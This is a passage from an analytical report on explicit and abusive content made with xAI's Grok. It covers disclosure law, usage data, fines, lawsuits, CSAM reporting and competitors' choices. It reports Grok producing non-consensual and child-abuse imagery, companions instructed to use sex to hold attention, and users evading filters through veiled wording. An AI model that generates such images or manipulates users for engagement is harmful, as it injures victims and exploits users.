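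Investors also face the problem that SpaceX may not have had a figure to disclose for the NSFW share of Grok's traffic, since an estimate by two employees is not a company statistic. SpaceX could have described this pattern of use in words, as it did with the risks, but a court would be reluctant to blame it for omitting a number if nobody had calculated it.

On the public evidence, a claim based on revenue looks weak, because explicit use probably brought in a small part of SpaceX's income. A claim that the image and video counts were a half-truth looks stronger, though far from certain, since SpaceX said nothing about what the images showed and warned about explicit content elsewhere in the same document. An internal chart from before June showing that most of Grok Imagine's output was pornographic would considerably strengthen the second claim, because it would show that SpaceX knew this,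 could measure it, and still published the flattering count without the context.

A court would probably also look at the share price after The Information published its article on 24 June. If the price barely moved on news that most of Grok's traffic was explicit, SpaceX could argue that investors didn't consider it important. A sharp fall with no other cause would suggest that they did.

### Whether anyone has sued

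As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued SpaceX for not telling investors what share of Grok's traffic is NSFW. SpaceX has made such suits unusually difficult, so the lack of one isn't good evidence that the omission was lawful.

SpaceX requires shareholder disputes to go to arbitration or to a specialised business court in Texas, and it prohibits class actions, in which many investors sue together. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers said that shareholders would certainly challenge this untested arrangement in court, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. SpaceX acknowledged in its list of risks that the rules could limit shareholders' ability to bring claims or make doing so more expensive.

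Without a class action, most small investors have little reason to sue. Someone who bought 100 shares at $135 would have paid $13,500. If the omission had inflated the price by 2%, that person could recover at most about $270, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer or an expert on share prices. A pension fund with millions of shares would have more reason to sue.

Investors would also need to have lost money. Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price the investor paid, or below the offering price if the investor paid more than that. SpaceX could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. For example, the shares dropped 11% after the company's first quarterly results, which showed how much it was spending on AI.

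Buyers still have time to sue. They generally have one year from when they discovered the omission, or should have, and no more than three years from the offering. If the year began with The Information's article, it ends in June 2027.

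## What happens to usage when explicit content is restricted

Explicit use probably brings in too little money to give xAI a strong reason to protect it. xAI's managers could still want to protect it if they cared more about growth than fees, and if restrictions would drive people away. There is good evidence that they cared about growth, but it is much harder to tell how many people xAI would lose, because it has never banned explicit material altogether.

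### How much managers wanted growth

The Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui and colleagues, published in February 2026, is the most detailed account of xAI's turn towards sexual material. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some of their claims are much better supported than others.

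| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing content | A copy of the waiver, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| xAI instructed its companions to use emotion, and in Ani's case sex, to keep users talking | Source code from Grok's website, which the Post verified |
| Musk championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting | Two unnamed people |
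| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could make illegal sexual images | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| xAI first told staff to skip sexual material, then dropped that rule by summer 2025 | Three unnamed people for the original rule, two for the change |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | One unnamed worker's estimate |

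The companion instructions are the best evidence that xAI used sexual content to hold people's attention, because xAI wrote them and they don't depend on a former employee's memory or resentment. In them, xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous, and to be "always a little horny". Another companion was supposed to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now".

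The "user active seconds" metric is weaker evidence because it is known only from two anonymous accounts, and it counts an hour of homework help the same as an hour of flirting. But a manager who wanted to raise the score would have good reason to favour companions, since people talk to them for a long time.

Staff received the waiver weeks before Musk left his government post in May 2025, so the turn towards sexual material began before he was constantly at xAI's offices. He may have ordered it from a distance, but the Post doesn't report that he did.

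Musk's public posts also show that he wanted growth. As criticism of the undressing images mounted in January, he boasted that Grok was reaching number one on the App Store "in one country after another" and wrote that "heavy usage growth" was slowing its replies. But he attributed Grok's popularity to its up-to-date information, not its pictures.

This describes xAI up to January 2026, and its priorities may have changed since. In November, SpaceX laid off most of the team behind Grok Imagine, the product that probably attracts the most explicit use. That would be an odd choice for a company that saw such use as its main source of growth, although SpaceX may have planned to give the work to others.

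### What xAI restricted and what it left alone

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a picture someone else had posted. People were already asking Grok to undress women. One worker on the image generator had often seen such requests since the spring, and a June post on X about the problem got more than 27 million views.

The requests surged around New Year, when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. Masnick and Bode's *Grok stories* reports that he got it by asking Grok to put his head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck, and that he then replied "perfect". He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences".

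Around 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. Critics objected that the company was now charging for abuse. People could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app.

On 14 January X announced that it was banning all users, including subscribers, from using @grok to put real people in revealing clothing. It also said that both X and the Grok app would block such images where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app after the announcement.

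xAI seems to have tightened its filters again in the spring, judging by complaints from subscribers. People still found ways around them. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of WIRED's June investigation, reports that users had learned to describe intimate scenes in veiled terms instead of asking for them directly. Canada's privacy commissioner said at about the same time that he had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

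None of these measures banned pornography of invented adults, written erotica or sexual chat with the companions. If Grok lost users after January, we can learn from that how users respond when a company stops some sexual edits of real people and charges for image tools, but not how they would respond to a ban on lawful explicit material. The June estimate came five months after the main restrictions. If the two employees were describing Grok at that time, explicit requests were still a majority after xAI had restricted the most notorious kind.

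### Downloads, visits and users

Grok became more popular during the scandal. Its worldwide daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Post. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites another analytics firm, Apptopia, which put daily downloads at around 500,000 in late December and close to a million in early January. Apptopia also found that Grok's share of daily US users of chatbot apps rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January.

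That share had been 1.6% in January 2025, so about three-quarters of the year's gain came before the scandal. Some of the earlier growth may also have come from sexual content, since xAI launched the companions and Spicy mode in the summer of 2025. Grok's mostly male user base is weak evidence of pornographic use. Apptopia found that 82% of its weekly users were men, compared with 77.8% for Claude, which has no comparable adult features.

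Grok's monthly downloads then fell by nearly 60% between January and April, according to AppMagic data reported by the Wall Street Journal and relayed by Social Media Today. Similarweb's estimates of Grok's web visits also fell. Aigazine, a small site about AI, gives Similarweb's January total as 385.7 million visits, or about 12.4 million a day. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for March and April, and the marketing site PPC Land reports Similarweb's estimates of each chatbot's share of web traffic.

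| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads (AppMagic) | Over 20 million in January | About 8.3 million in April | Down 59% |
| Daily web visits (Similarweb) | 12.4 million in January | 9.3 million in April | Down 25% |
| Daily app users (Similarweb) | 13.9 million in March | 12.2 million in April | Down 12.5% |
| Share of chatbot web traffic (Similarweb) | 3.7% in late February | 2.8% in late May | Down 0.9 points |
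| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | First quarter of 2026 | April and May | Down 5% |

Comparisons with the previous year look much better for Grok. In April it had 83.5% more daily app users and 42.4% more web visits than in April 2025. Its share of web traffic in May was the same as a year before, because other chatbots had grown too.

Downloads are the exception. Sensor Tower found that they were 22% lower in April and May than a year earlier, according to Barchart. Most downloads come from new users, so downloads can fall while the number of regular users rises. This makes them a poor measure of how many existing users xAI lost.

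More recent figures show no collapse in usage. Similarweb's July estimates, reported by The Next Web, put Grok's monthly app users in the United States 117% above the year before. Grok grew faster than ChatGPT (87%) and Gemini (31%), but far slower than Claude (349%). In October, Gerut still listed Grok among the reasons for SpaceX's growing AI revenue. SpaceX hasn't published a user count since March, so the effect of any changes xAI made in the second half of 2026 is unknown.

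### Why usage fell after January

Much of the fall was probably a return to normal after a burst of publicity. If January's 20 million downloads were 72% above December's level, December had about 11.6 million, and a return to that level would account for about 70% of the drop to 8.3 million in April. Apptopia's figure of 500,000 a day implies a higher level before the scandal, about 15.5 million a month, so the end of the surge would account for nearly 40% of the drop. Both calculations combine figures from firms that use different methods, but in both, April's downloads are well below their level before the scandal.

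The web figures fit the same explanation. Aigazine reports that new visitors made up 53.79% of Grok's visitors in January, and that their number had risen by 74.83% since December. If the extra newcomers had left and everyone else had stayed, Grok would have lost about 23% of its January visitors. That is close to the 25% fall in visits, but newcomers probably visited less often than regular users, so losing them would have reduced visits by less than 23%.

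We can't separate the effects of the publicity from those of the restrictions. Some of the newcomers wanted to undress people in photos and left when Grok stopped doing it, while others were curious about a chatbot in the news and would have left anyway. Download counts don't distinguish between the two groups. X also introduced its restrictions within about two weeks of the surge starting, so we have little idea how long interest would have lasted without them.

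Social Media Today suggests that interest fell because X put some of Grok's functions behind a subscription. This is plausible, but the fall would then be an effect of price as much as of content, since people who used those functions for non-explicit material also had to pay.

Charging for images may have persuaded some people to subscribe. Grok's paying subscribers rose from about 0.9 million to 1.9 million between December and March, though the new cheap plan probably helped. There is less sign of an increase in the United States. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping* cites a Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 American AI users, in which 0.174% said they paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. Only about 450 respondents paid for Grok, so random error alone could shift the share by around 9% either way. The number of subscribers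 could also have grown while their share stayed flat, since more Americans were using AI.

National blocks explain little of the decline. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, but all three had restored access by early February. Between March and April, daily app users fell 15.6% in the United States, where there was no block, compared with 12.5% worldwide.

Competition is a better explanation for Grok's decline in the spring. Between March and April, Claude's daily app users rose from 16 million to 23 million and Gemini's from 12.4 million to 14.8 million. Gemini had already been gaining before the scandal, and its share of the US app market rose from 14.7% to 25.2% in the year to January (Fortune, 2026). Grok was in the top ten in Apple's App Store in January, but by mid-May it had dropped to 20th, according to *Could A Grok Disaster Threaten The SpaceX Valuation?*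 (McIntyre, 2026).

Keith Snyder, an analyst who recommended selling SpaceX shares, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, that "other people can do everything better right now". His claim is too strong if "everything" includes pornography, which Grok's main rivals did not offer. But it would explain why people who wanted help with work or study left. Restricting explicit content would not have driven those users away.

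X blocked images of real people in bikinis or underwear only where such images were illegal. If the restrictions drove users away, usage should have fallen further in those places than elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. The faster fall in the United States is weak evidence against a large effect, since Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after the January announcement. However, that evidence covers only one month, and xAI may have changed the American rules by then.

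### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some subscribers objected to tighter moderation. In July 2026, *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) published complaints about Grok that the technology site Gizmodo had obtained through a freedom of information request to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that handles consumer complaints. The FTC said it had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them.

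One complaint came from a person in Minnesota who had taken up an offer of three months of SuperGrok, Grok's main paid plan, at $10 a month instead of $30. The video generator worked for a few weeks, but in May it began to reject nearly every prompt, including prompts and images it had accepted before. The subscriber found the Grok forum on Reddit full of people with the same problem and called the change a "bait and switch". The subscriber didn't say what the videos showed, so we can only guess that they were sexual.

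A Texan wrote in April about trouble making "100% explicit" deepfakes and wanted everything "completely uncensored". Someone in New Jersey, who had used Grok for creative writing since December, complained that it now refused to write about kidnappings and lectured users on morality. The second complaint shows that stricter filters can annoy people who aren't asking for anything sexual.

Other users wanted refunds. One wrote that a bank had investigated and refunded the whole payment because there had been "a mass cancellation". SpaceX has released no subscriber count since March that could show whether one happened, and the user may have meant only that many people on a forum said they were cancelling.

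These complaints are good evidence that some customers cared about moderation, but they can't show how many. People who write to a federal agency are unusually angry or persistent, and most customers who are satisfied or cancel without trouble never write. Even if subscribers had filed all 873 complaints, they would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the 1.9 million people who were paying in March. Some complaints weren't about moderation, such as those from people who had asked Grok whether a stranger was a scammer.

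The 153 complaints may not be representative of the 873, since Novak doesn't say how the FTC chose which to release. Many were about difficulty cancelling or limits on use. Complaints about explicit content could also be underrepresented, because many people would be too embarrassed to tell the government that a chatbot had refused to make them pornography. Novak couldn't verify the individual complaints, and xAI didn't answer questions about them.

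The complaints suggest that xAI was willing to frustrate paying customers in the spring of 2026. If xAI had valued explicit use above everything else, it would have been more careful to avoid frustrating those who paid for it.

### Tumblr and Replika

Two other companies went further than xAI and removed lawful sexual content that their users had come to expect.

Tumblr, a blogging and social network, announced a ban on adult content on 3 December 2018 and began enforcing it two weeks later. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store in November because of child sexual abuse material. The Verge, citing Similarweb, reported in March 2019 that monthly visits had fallen 29%, from 521 million in December to 370 million in February. February is three days shorter, so visits per day fell less, by about 21%, from 16.8 million to 13.2 million. Some people may also have visited more than usual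 in December to save their blogs or say goodbye, which would exaggerate the drop.

Even a fall of a fifth within two months is large, and adult blogs seem to have been a minority of the site. In 2013, Similarweb classified about 11% of Tumblr's 200,000 most visited blogs as adult. That figure was five years old by the time of the ban and counts blogs rather than visits, so we can't tell whether Tumblr lost more traffic than its adult blogs had attracted. A ban can also drive away people who didn't come for pornography. Tumblr's filters wrongly flagged many harmless pictures, and the ban disrupted communities that artists and gay and transgender users had built there.

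Tumblr had lost much of its value before the ban, so its 2019 sale price, which people often cite as proof of what the ban cost, doesn't reflect the ban alone. Yahoo bought the site for $1.1 billion in 2013 and had written off $712 million of its value by 2016, more than two years before the ban. Verizon, its later owner, sold it in 2019 for a reported sum of less than $3 million. In 2022 Tumblr allowed nudity again, but not depictions of sex acts.

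Replika is an AI companion app, and many of its users treated their companion as a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Users reported grief and anger, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March the company restored the old behaviour, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

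Reuters reported at the time that Replika had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. At the advertised price of $69.99 a year, those subscribers would have brought in up to $17.5 million annually. Luka didn't publish how many cancelled, so we can't calculate what the restriction cost. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the only way to make up for users' loss was to give them their partners back as they had been. Within about two months, the company reversed the restriction for customers who were already attached to the product, possibly out of concern for distressed people, fear of cancellations, or both.

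Replika's experience is a good guide to what might happen if xAI removed sexual role-play from Ani, since both products encourage a lasting attachment to one character. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen across Grok as a whole, because most people don't go to Grok for a relationship, and fewer than one in fifty Grok users paid, compared with about one in eight Replika users.

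Tumblr resembles Grok more in its variety of uses, but Tumblr's users depended on each other. When a popular artist left, followers had less reason to visit. A person who uses Grok to repair a spreadsheet loses nothing when someone else stops making explicit videos with it, so a general loss of users is less likely for Grok than it was for Tumblr. But Grok users who want explicit material might leave faster, because chatbot users leave behind no friends or followers and can switch to a rival in minutes.

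A ban would almost certainly reduce Grok's requests by far more than its number of users. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 users, 20 people send 65% of the requests, all of them for explicit images, and account for 60% of the time spent. If the company bans those images, and half of the 20 leave while the other ten stay and occasionally ask for something else, it loses 10% of its users but more than half of its requests and time spent. If xAI's managers still judged Grok by "user active seconds", they would see such a ban as a disaster despite the small loss of users.

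## What explicit content costs xAI, and why other companies refused it

xAI would lose some users if it restricted explicit content, but they are worth keeping only if that content brings in more money than it costs. Grok's subscribers pay roughly $228 million to $684 million a year, only part of it for explicit content. Lawful pornography of invented adults has cost xAI little so far. Non-consensual images and CSAM have led to investigations and lawsuits that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts and regulators have not decided most of them.

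### The cost of lawful pornography

Where pornography is legal, the main duty is usually to keep children away from it. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026), Britain's online-safety regulator, fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. Later that month, it opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, had met its duty to protect children. Fines totalling £730,000 would have little effect on xAI, since Grok's subscribers pay that much in about two days even at the lowest assumed price.

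A company can lose more money from visitors driven away by age checks than from fines. Aylo said in October 2025 that Pornhub's British traffic had fallen 77% since checks became compulsory that July, though some of those visitors were probably using software that hides their location. Strict checks at xAI would probably deter free users more than subscribers, because many subscribers already pay by credit card, which is one accepted proof of age in Britain. If so, xAI's traffic would fall by more than its revenue.

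xAI avoided much of this cost by not verifying ages, at least until Common Sense Media finished its tests in January 2026. That may not last. The FTC is examining how xAI and other companies assessed the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, and SpaceX lists the inquiry among its risks.

### Fines over abusive images

Five sets of authorities outside the United States have been examining Grok's sexual images. None is known to have imposed a fine over them by early December 2026.

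- **Britain:** Ofcom began investigating X in January 2026 over illegal images made with Grok. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October.
- **European Union:** The European Commission opened a case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still treating the case as open on 3 December.
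- **Ireland:** The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February into how Grok on X used Europeans' personal data, including children's.
- **Canada:** The privacy commissioner began investigating xAI in January and was still unconvinced by its restrictions in June. Canadian privacy law at the time gave him no power to impose fines.
- **France:** Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that covers sexual deepfakes and CSAM.

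The Commission fined X €120 million, or about $140 million, in December 2025 over a blue checkmark it considered deceptive, X's advertising archive, and X's treatment of outside researchers. The fine was unrelated to Grok's images. X is challenging it in court. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

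European and British law caps fines at a percentage of worldwide revenue. The table applies those percentages to 2025 revenue, first for SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X and Grok, and then for all of SpaceX.

| Law | Maximum fine | Based on the AI segment | Based on all of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% | $192 million | $1,120 million |
| EU data protection law | 4% | $128 million | $747 million |
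| British Online Safety Act | 10% | $320 million | $1,867 million |
| Total | | $640 million | $3,734 million |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and they might not count the whole company's revenue. But the Commission addressed its 2025 decision to X, xAI and Musk together, so it could try to count more than X's revenue. The possible fines are also growing with revenue. The AI segment brought in about $10.9 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. Most of that came from renting out computers.

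Three maximum fines, calculated from the AI segment's 2025 revenue, would total slightly less than Grok's subscribers pay in a year at the highest assumed price. A company might accept that one-time cost to protect its annual income. But protecting that income would be a poor reason to tolerate abusive images, because the people who make them bring in only a small part of it.

The rules on abuse are also getting stricter. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

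Losing access to a country could cost SpaceX more than a fine. The company warned investors about this risk, but Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. SpaceX's internet and communications business, mainly Starlink, had revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025. Losing 6% of that would cost as much as the highest estimate of Grok's yearly subscription revenue. But there is no sign that any country has restricted Starlink because of Grok, and the three Asian countries that blocked the chatbot in January restored access within weeks.

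### The lawsuits

Victims began suing over Grok's images in January 2026. SpaceX describes two proposed class actions, filed in federal court in California on 23 January and 16 March, with claims that include negligence and violation of privacy. The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and any profits xAI made from the images. The city of Baltimore sued on 24 March under its consumer protection law.

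The cost depends heavily on how many people can join the March case. One US law lets victims of certain child sexual exploitation crimes claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their loss, so a thousand successful claims would cost xAI $150 million. To win, victims would have to show that xAI itself broke one of the criminal laws the statute covers, which usually means proving that it acted knowingly. SpaceX says the case includes federal claims but doesn't name the laws.

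Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and both lawsuits focus on how the companies designed and described Grok. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a Spicy mode "built to produce nudity" to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of people. He calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". According to Rankin, Virginia also says that xAI "simply made that generation profitable" when it limited image tools to paying users in January. Oregon makes similar claims.

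Virginia argues that most major AI developers prevent non-consensual images by designing their products not to make sexualised images. If a court accepts that as the standard, xAI's decision to allow lawful nudity could count against it in a case about abuse, and lawful pornography would become much more expensive to offer. SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its tools.

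Virginia accuses the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards and is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each misleading statement is one, ten statements would cost $25,000, but if each Virginian who relied on a statement is one, 100,000 people would bring the total to $250 million. Reaching $684 million would take about 274,000 violations.

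### What the litigation reserve covers

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for probable legal losses by 31 December 2025. The WIRED article *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* described the reserve as partly for complaints about Grok's sexualised images. But SpaceX doesn't divide the reserve by case, so Grok's share could be zero.

The dates give some reason to doubt that much of the money was for Grok. Companies set aside money for a loss when it is probable and they can reasonably estimate it. The earliest lawsuit over Grok's images that SpaceX lists began on 23 January 2026, more than three weeks after the date of the reserve. Accountants can sometimes include later events before they finish a year's books, so some of the money could still have been for Grok, but SpaceX would have had to estimate its loss from a lawsuit that had barely begun.

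Other cases could explain most of the reserve. A jury had ordered Twitter to pay $105 million for infringing a video patent, and the judge added $67 million in interest. If SpaceX set aside the full amounts for that case and the €120 million European fine, the two would make up about $312 million, or 59% of the reserve. SpaceX was also facing a copyright case from music publishers and privacy cases in the Netherlands.

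As the Grok lawsuits multiplied, the reserve fell from $399 million at the end of March 2026 to $354 million in the quarterly report that SpaceX filed in August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX may have settled or paid other claims, which would hide any money it added for Grok. Still, the fall suggests that its lawyers did not yet consider a large, measurable loss over the images probable. Such a loss could still come, because a company can owe far more than it could estimate in advance.

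### App stores, advertisers, payment companies and governments

Companies that xAI depends on could punish it faster than a court could. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, but the app was still there in May. The threat may have helped persuade xAI to tighten its rules, though regulators and the public were demanding the same thing.

Apple can also remove apps over lawful content, because its rules prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material". It removed Tumblr's app over CSAM shortly before Tumblr banned nearly all adult content. If Apple enforced its pornography rule strictly, xAI would have to block much of what Grok Imagine makes in its iPhone app or lose the app. People could still use the website, as they do for other pornography.

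Nobody has shown that Grok's images cost X any advertising revenue. SpaceX does warn investors that advertisers rarely make long commitments and can leave when they see offensive content on X, so an effect is possible.

In August 2021, OnlyFans, a site where people sell subscriptions to mostly explicit photos and videos, announced a ban on sexually explicit content and blamed pressure from banks. It dropped the plan six days later, saying it had received the assurances it needed. OnlyFans was prepared to ban the material that had made it successful because it couldn't operate without banks and payment companies to collect and pay out money.

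xAI is less exposed, because most people use Grok for free. But SpaceX says that it must follow payment companies' contractual rules, and it has been planning a payment service on X, which would make it more dependent on banks. No bank or card company is known to have cut off Grok. A milder penalty would be higher fees, which banks often charge adult businesses. An extra five percentage points on $684 million would cost $34 million a year.

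At least one government customer has not shown much concern either. SpaceX sells AI products to the US government, along with launches and satellites, and the government can cancel those contracts at any time. Yet on 12 January 2026, at the height of the scandal over the images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

### Blocking child abuse material while allowing pornography

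A company that refuses all explicit images needs to recognise nudity and sex. One that allows pornography of adults also has to judge how old an invented person looks, because there is no real age to check.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts for explicit images, including 1,000 for CSAM. If it bans all explicit images and its filter blocks 99% of these prompts, 10 of the CSAM prompts get through. If it instead allows adult pornography, and its filter blocks 95% of CSAM prompts and 5% of lawful ones, 50 CSAM prompts get through and about 50,000 lawful prompts are blocked. The service could use a stricter filter that blocks 99% of CSAM prompts, but if that filter also blocked 20% of lawful prompts, it would block about 200,000 of them.

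These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. When xAI tightens its filters, it risks losing some customers who pay for lawful material, as the subscribers' complaints to the FTC suggest. This gives xAI a commercial reason to accept a weaker filter, even if it earns nothing from people who want CSAM.

The number of reports that xAI sends to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected CSAM, gives some idea of the work involved. In a letter of 22 April 2026, Wifredo Fernández, who handles government affairs for xAI in the Americas, told Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley that xAI had sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 in 2026 up to that date (Fernández, 2026). The daily average rose from about 370 to about 1,130.

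The rise doesn't show that abuse tripled, since xAI may have become better at finding it. Some of the 2026 reports may be corrected versions of old ones. NCMEC told xAI in late 2025 that its reports lacked details that would help the police, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. Even if the 2026 total includes one resubmitted report for each of those users, the daily rate of new reports would still have more than doubled.

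xAI gave a lower figure in a court filing three months later. It counted 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, along with 52,222 suspended accounts and at least 244 arrests. A total can't fall from 127,000 to 73,604 as the year goes on, so xAI must have counted different things or made a mistake. It may have left out the resubmitted reports or those from some of its products.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 included the additional details NCMEC had asked for, and that xAI had begun adding internet addresses that help the police locate users. But Masnick and Bode describe one of the victims' lawsuits, in which a girl from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 images related to CSAM from a photograph taken when she was 11. She says xAI's report to NCMEC in February included only the original photograph, and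 that the company did not respond when police asked for the generated images and internet address information. Fernández doesn't say when xAI began adding internet addresses, so both accounts could be true if it started after February.

xAI could afford far more protection than the two- or three-person safety team it reportedly had for most of 2025. Spending five minutes on each of 1,130 reports a day would take about 17 full-time reviewers, who would cost around $2.5 million a year at $150,000 each. Even 200 safety specialists at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, less than a tenth of the highest estimate of subscription revenue. Better filters and more reviewers would still make mistakes.

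The premise that xAI gains more from explicit content than it loses is therefore plausible for lawful pornography, which brings in some money and has so far cost little. It is much weaker for abusive images, which probably bring in very little and are the subject of nearly all the lawsuits and investigations.

### Suing a user

xAI has also tried to pass some of the cost on to users. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make CSAM and explicit images of people without their consent. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

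The terms require users to compensate xAI for certain losses they cause. xAI wants the court to make the man cover the cost of any lawsuits his alleged victims bring against it. One man probably couldn't pay much of that, so the case probably matters more to xAI as a warning to other users and as support for its argument that the person who writes the prompt is responsible.

Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do online, but he objects to xAI suing someone over a use of its tool that the company made possible, after Musk had publicly joked about the trend for undressing people. He also points out that xAI relies on its terms of service, which cover much more than crimes, so it could use the same argument against users who have broken no law.

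Stanciuc notes that xAI faces the opposite argument in several courts, including the High Court in London, where a claimant argues that a developer is responsible for what its users make. A court could accept both positions, holding the user responsible for making an image and xAI responsible for selling a product that made it too easily. So winning against the user would not necessarily protect xAI from claims by his victims.

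### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI considered the same market and decided against it. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, under a policy of treating adult users like adults. The company postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026, delayed it again in early March, and dropped the plan later that month. It does not appear to have revived the plan by early December.

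Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* attributes the decision to safety worries among investors and OpenAI's staff. Investors had seen Grok generate CSAM and then continue to make non-consensual images after xAI issued a fix. OpenAI was also worried about children, because its age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time. If that error rate held for minors, the system would treat over 100,000 of every million as adults. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for relatives' suicides, so it had particular reason to avoid another product that could harm young people.

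The reported reasons for refusing explicit content did not include a lack of demand. Axios cites estimates by Semrush, a web-analytics firm, that the most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, compared with 1.2 billion for Netflix. About one in five American adults had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to researchers at Brigham Young University.

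Other large companies did not announce a launch. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in October 2025 that the company would not provide erotica. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content, and Google prohibits using its models to make pornography.

### Why xAI chose differently

xAI had less business to put at risk. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from business customers. If explicit content brought in $684 million, the company would lose all of that gain if just 3.4% of its business revenue left in protest. In 2025 xAI probably earned no more than a few tens of millions of dollars from developers using its models, so even losing all of them would have cost little. SpaceX itself told investors that it had few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors.

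xAI's small share of the market also gave it a reason to allow explicit content. People who want help with work can choose ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but those services refuse most explicit requests. A permissive chatbot could attract users without being better at anything else. OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot, so additional users were worth less to it relative to the damage a scandal could do to the rest of its business. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that OpenAI was in the business of productivity rather than entertainment and that adult content was "not worth it".

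This difference has narrowed since xAI launched Spicy mode. SpaceX now sells computing power to large customers and owns Cursor, which many businesses use. There is no evidence that any of these customers objects to what Grok makes. But SpaceX has more to lose if they do, so explicit content is probably a worse commercial bet for it at the end of 2026 than in 2025.

Reputation matters less to a company when the people who worry about it can't overrule its owner. OpenAI's investors apparently helped stop its plan. At SpaceX, Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, and only holders of a class of shares that he mostly owned could vote to remove him as chief executive. Other investors who objected to explicit content could sell their shares, but they couldn't make him ban it.

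Musk also seems to approve of adult content. In March 2026, two months after the scandal and before the June estimate, he repeated his R-rated-film standard for Grok Imagine, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. xAI had promoted Grok from the beginning, before it had an image generator or companions, as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected. Musk may therefore have allowed explicit content because he thinks adults should be free to make it, and welcomed the traffic that resulted. If so, xAI might keep it even at a loss, and the size of the NSFW share would explain less of the company's conduct than the incentive argument implies.

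### The case for allowing it

There is a good case for letting adults make lawful pornography with AI. A picture of an invented person doesn't require anyone's consent to be depicted. Some performers in filmed pornography face coercion, so generated images could spare people harm if they replaced some of it. A private company is free to refuse this business, but accepting it is not wrong in itself.

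Broad bans also affect people who aren't looking for pornography, such as romance novelists, people with medical questions and artists who draw nudes. And if one company bans explicit content, some users would move to models they can run on their own computers, where nobody checks prompts or reports suspected CSAM. xAI at least keeps records and sends reports to NCMEC.

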